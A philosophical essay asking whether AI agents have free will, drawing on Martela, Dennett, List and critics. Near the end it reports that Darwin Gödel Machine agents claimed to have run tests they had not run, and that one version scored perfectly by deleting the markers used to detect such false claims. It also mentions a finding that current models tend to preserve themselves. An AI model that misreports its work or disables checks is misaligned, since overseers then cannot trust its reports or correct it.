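The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela argued in 2025 that some existing machines have free will. His paper (abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*) concerns language models combined with a memory and with components for planning and acting. His two cases are Voyager, a program that plays the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone with the abilities of today's unmanned aircraft.

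Martela uses List's conditions to argue that the only workable way to explain what Voyager and Spitenik do is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He calls this *functional* free will, and he does not claim that they are conscious or that their intentions alter physical chains of causes. List agrees with much of this but dislikes the label, because it suggests that Voyager lacks some better, physical kind of free will.

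Voyager shows both the appeal of the argument and its limits. It proposes its own next task, writes a short program to carry it out, and saves the programs that work. Someone watching it would naturally say that it is trying to make a better pickaxe. But its makers gave it the standing aim of discovering as many different things as possible, and nothing in its design lets it evaluate whether that aim is worth pursuing. Spitenik is imaginary, so it can only show how we would describe such a drone if it existed.

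Martela claims only that these agents are a step closer to being responsible for what they do. He says that the more freedom they have, the more they need a moral compass. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he says that developers who instruct an AI pass on their own moral convictions to it. Parents do the same with their children, and on Dennett's test this does not make an AI less free if it can later question those convictions.

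Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, looked for this openness directly, using criteria drawn partly from Dennett. She made the model deterministic, so that the same prompt always produced the same output, and presented it with moral dilemmas. She then added complications, such as a personal relationship or social pressure, and prompted the model to review its answers. It revised its choices in response to new information and inconsistencies, and she concluded that it had features of moral agency.

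Revising an inconsistent answer is a sign that a machine responds to reasons, but giving way to social pressure is not. An agent responds to reasons only if it changes its answer for good reasons and keeps it under pressure that has nothing to do with the question. Martela mentions a version of ChatGPT that its makers withdrew because it was too eager to please. A better experiment would resemble McCarthy's with the apes. It would mix good and bad arguments in combinations the model had not met before, and count how often the model changed its answer only for the good ones.

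Two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran think that List's conditions, and so Martela's, describe something less than free will. In *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, they distinguish three levels:

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Functional autonomy | Pursuing fixed goals flexibly, without a human stepping in |
| Strong free will | Also being able to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of values |
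| Moral responsibility | Also being sensitive to norms and able to reflect on reasons |

They place all present AI at the level of functional autonomy. They argue that revising ultimate goals requires conscious experience and emotions such as guilt and pride, because only a being that feels can care about a value. They also cite experiments in which people attributed free will to robots only if they believed the robots were conscious.

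Dennett would agree with part of this, because he too regarded a self-driving car that could not give up driving people around as a slave. But if revising an ultimate goal means revising it without relying on any other goal, people cannot do it either, since we always judge some of our desires by others. If it means only that no goal is permanently safe from criticism, the demand is reasonable, but Voyager does not meet it.

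Dennett took a middle position on emotion. Spock shows that the law does not require feeling, but Dennett thought HAL would need states that shift its attention and set its priorities as emotions do, because people who lack such states after brain damage make poor decisions. He left open whether these states would be real emotions. An incompatibilist, or someone who believes experience is irreducible, may call them imitations, but Dennett could ask what real emotions would add to the machine's ability to take a reason seriously.

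The Tehran philosophers also fear that developers will escape blame by saying that the system made the decision. This is a serious worry about the law, but it assumes that blaming the system leaves less blame for its developers. Just as Diana and Ernie can both be responsible, developers could be fully to blame for releasing a dangerous agent, whatever blame the agent deserved.

A compatibilist can also take a position between Martela and his critics. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that current reasoning models respond weakly to reasons and tend to preserve themselves, and she calls them emergent agents. She reserves free intentional action for later models with continuity over time and a stable personality. Her view resembles Dennett's view that children develop free will gradually.

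### Dennett's doubts about current systems

Dennett did not think any machine of his day was free. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019), an article adapted from his essay "What Can We Do?", he called AI "parasitic on human intelligence" because it extracts patterns from whatever people have written, including our bad habits. He thought such systems were not agents, because they could not be moved by reasons or reflect on their own thinking and goals. His example was Watson, the IBM program that won *Jeopardy!*. He expected that turning Watson into a rounded agent would be like turning a pocket calculator into Watson.

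Dennett thought the machines lacked the ability to criticise what they had absorbed and so go beyond it. Learning from other people cannot be the whole problem, since children do it too. In the interview with Cashin-Garbutt, he complained that the machines set no goals or explorations of their own and could hardly solve a new kind of problem.

Some of this is out of date, since programs like Voyager do set their own tasks and current systems solve problems that are new to everyone. The doubt about goals holds up better, because the tasks usually serve an aim that someone else chose.

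The same interview contains a test that people can still apply, which is whether someone can say "It seemed like a good idea at the time" and mean it. Dennett admired the sentence, though it sounds like a fool's excuse, because anyone who means it can judge her own past judgements and learn from them, as Jane did with her lies. A language model can easily produce the sentence. To mean it, a system would need a record of its earlier assessment, which many agents now keep as stored notes, and the lesson would have to change what it did next time. An agent that apologises for deleting a file and then deletes another for the same reason lacks the ability to learn from its past judgements.

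In his last years, Dennett worried that people would credit machines with too much understanding and give them too much authority. He wanted the law to hold companies accountable for humanlike touches that encourage unwarranted trust, and he proposed licensing the operators of powerful systems, as pharmacists and crane drivers are licensed. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reports that by 2023 he was also warning that these systems can reproduce and evolve. This is consistent with his denial that they were agents, since viruses also reproduce and evolve without being agents.

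### Promises and penalties

Dennett accepted that artificial agents could in principle become as autonomous and self-creating as any person. He thought we should not build them, partly because of concerns about responsibility. He once asked his students for the specifications of a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf rather than its owner's. The robot would have to understand the clauses, but the harder requirement is that it deserve the legal status of a responsible agent, which small children do not have.

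Dennett argued that the obstacle is that robots are like Superman, "too invulnerable to be able to make a credible promise". Locking up a robot would barely inconvenience it unless someone had given it a longing to travel that it could not switch off. Taking it apart would not kill it if a copy of its software survived. To show how much our morality depends on our vulnerability, he imagined that people could make weekly backups of themselves. Someone who died diving off a high bridge on Saturday could be restored on Sunday from Friday's backup.

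*Consciousness Not Needed* (Conscious Entities, 2019) calls it bleak to think that we can trust only those we can punish, and asks whether morality has other grounds. It does have others. Jane tells her friends the truth because she cares about them, and she would not lose her self-control if she learned that no prison could hold her. But her friends would then have less protection if she changed. So the argument from penalties explains why other members might refuse to admit an invulnerable robot to the moral agents club, but it does not show that the robot would lack the abilities that make up free will.

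Even that conclusion depends on what the robot wants. Nobody can imprison a company, but companies can sign contracts because they own things that a court can take away. A robot with long-term projects would also have something to lose, such as money, computing time or permission to continue, and a backup would not restore these. Dennett said that artificial agents would lack our vulnerability only "without special provision", though he feared that someone might waive the provision. Copying creates a harder problem, because if engineers made a thousand copies of a robot the day after it signed a contract, it would be unclear which of them was bound by it.

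### A program that rewrites its own code

Dennett said that Deep Blue could not examine and alter its own policies, but some later programs can. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues published in 2025, coding agents rewrite themselves. It is named after the Gödel machine, an older idea for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead of requiring a proof.

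The system begins with one simple agent, a language model with code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive and uses records of that agent's failures to propose an improvement. The agent then writes the improvement into its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the share of problems that the best agent solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. The changes included better editing tools, a step that produces several solutions and chooses between them, and a record of earlier attempts and why they had failed.

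Jane needed a record of past failures to correct her judgement about harmless lies, and the agents kept one without a human programmer telling them to. They modified themselves much more than Deep Blue did. But they could not alter the language model they ran on, the procedure that chose which agents to develop, or the tests. The researchers set the goal of a higher score, and no agent could decide that some other goal mattered more.

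The changes also happen across generations. The new code belongs to a new agent, and the old agent stays unchanged in the archive. In Dennett's scheme of four kinds of creature, the system as a whole is partly Darwinian, although its variations are not blind. No single agent regrets its own decision and then continues with its character reformed.

One incident shows that the system had no capacity to ask whether its measure of success was a good one. Agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they had not run, and the researchers set the system to reduce this. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect the false claims. A person might do the same, but we could ask her what the score was for, and she could see that she had defeated its purpose. The system changed its own means very effectively, but it had nothing that would make defeating that purpose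 matter.

### The cases compared

The table shows whether each of six cases meets the conditions. The "Compares outcomes" column is McCarthy's standard, and the last four columns together come close to Dennett's. The language-model agent keeps notes between tasks, and the child is about four years old.

| Case | Compares outcomes | Meets List's conditions | Tracks its own mistakes | Changes its own dispositions | Responds to reasons about its goals | Others can hold it to a promise |
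|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes | No, on List's view | No | No | No | No |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Probably | Partly | Partly, through its notes | Doubtful | No |
| Self-rewriting agent | Yes | Probably | Yes, in coding | Yes, but not its model or goal | No | No |
| Child | Yes | Yes | A little | A little | Sometimes | Only in small things |
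| Adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Dennett's standard therefore excludes ordinary gadgets, and none of the machines in the table meets it. The rows are also not ordered by cleverness. A language-model agent can discuss the ethics of lying far better than a four-year-old can. But the child cares whether her mother is cross, sometimes gives up a plan when someone explains why it is unkind, and will learn to do this without a designer deciding what she should want.

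The doubtful entries are also the ones most likely to change. Dennett's account allows for a machine with "Yes" in every column, and Dennett would have had to call it free. Anyone who finds this absurd would need to say which ability the machine still lacks. Kane and Strawson could answer that it would not be the original source of its goals, but on Strawson's view, adult humans are not the original source of their goals either.
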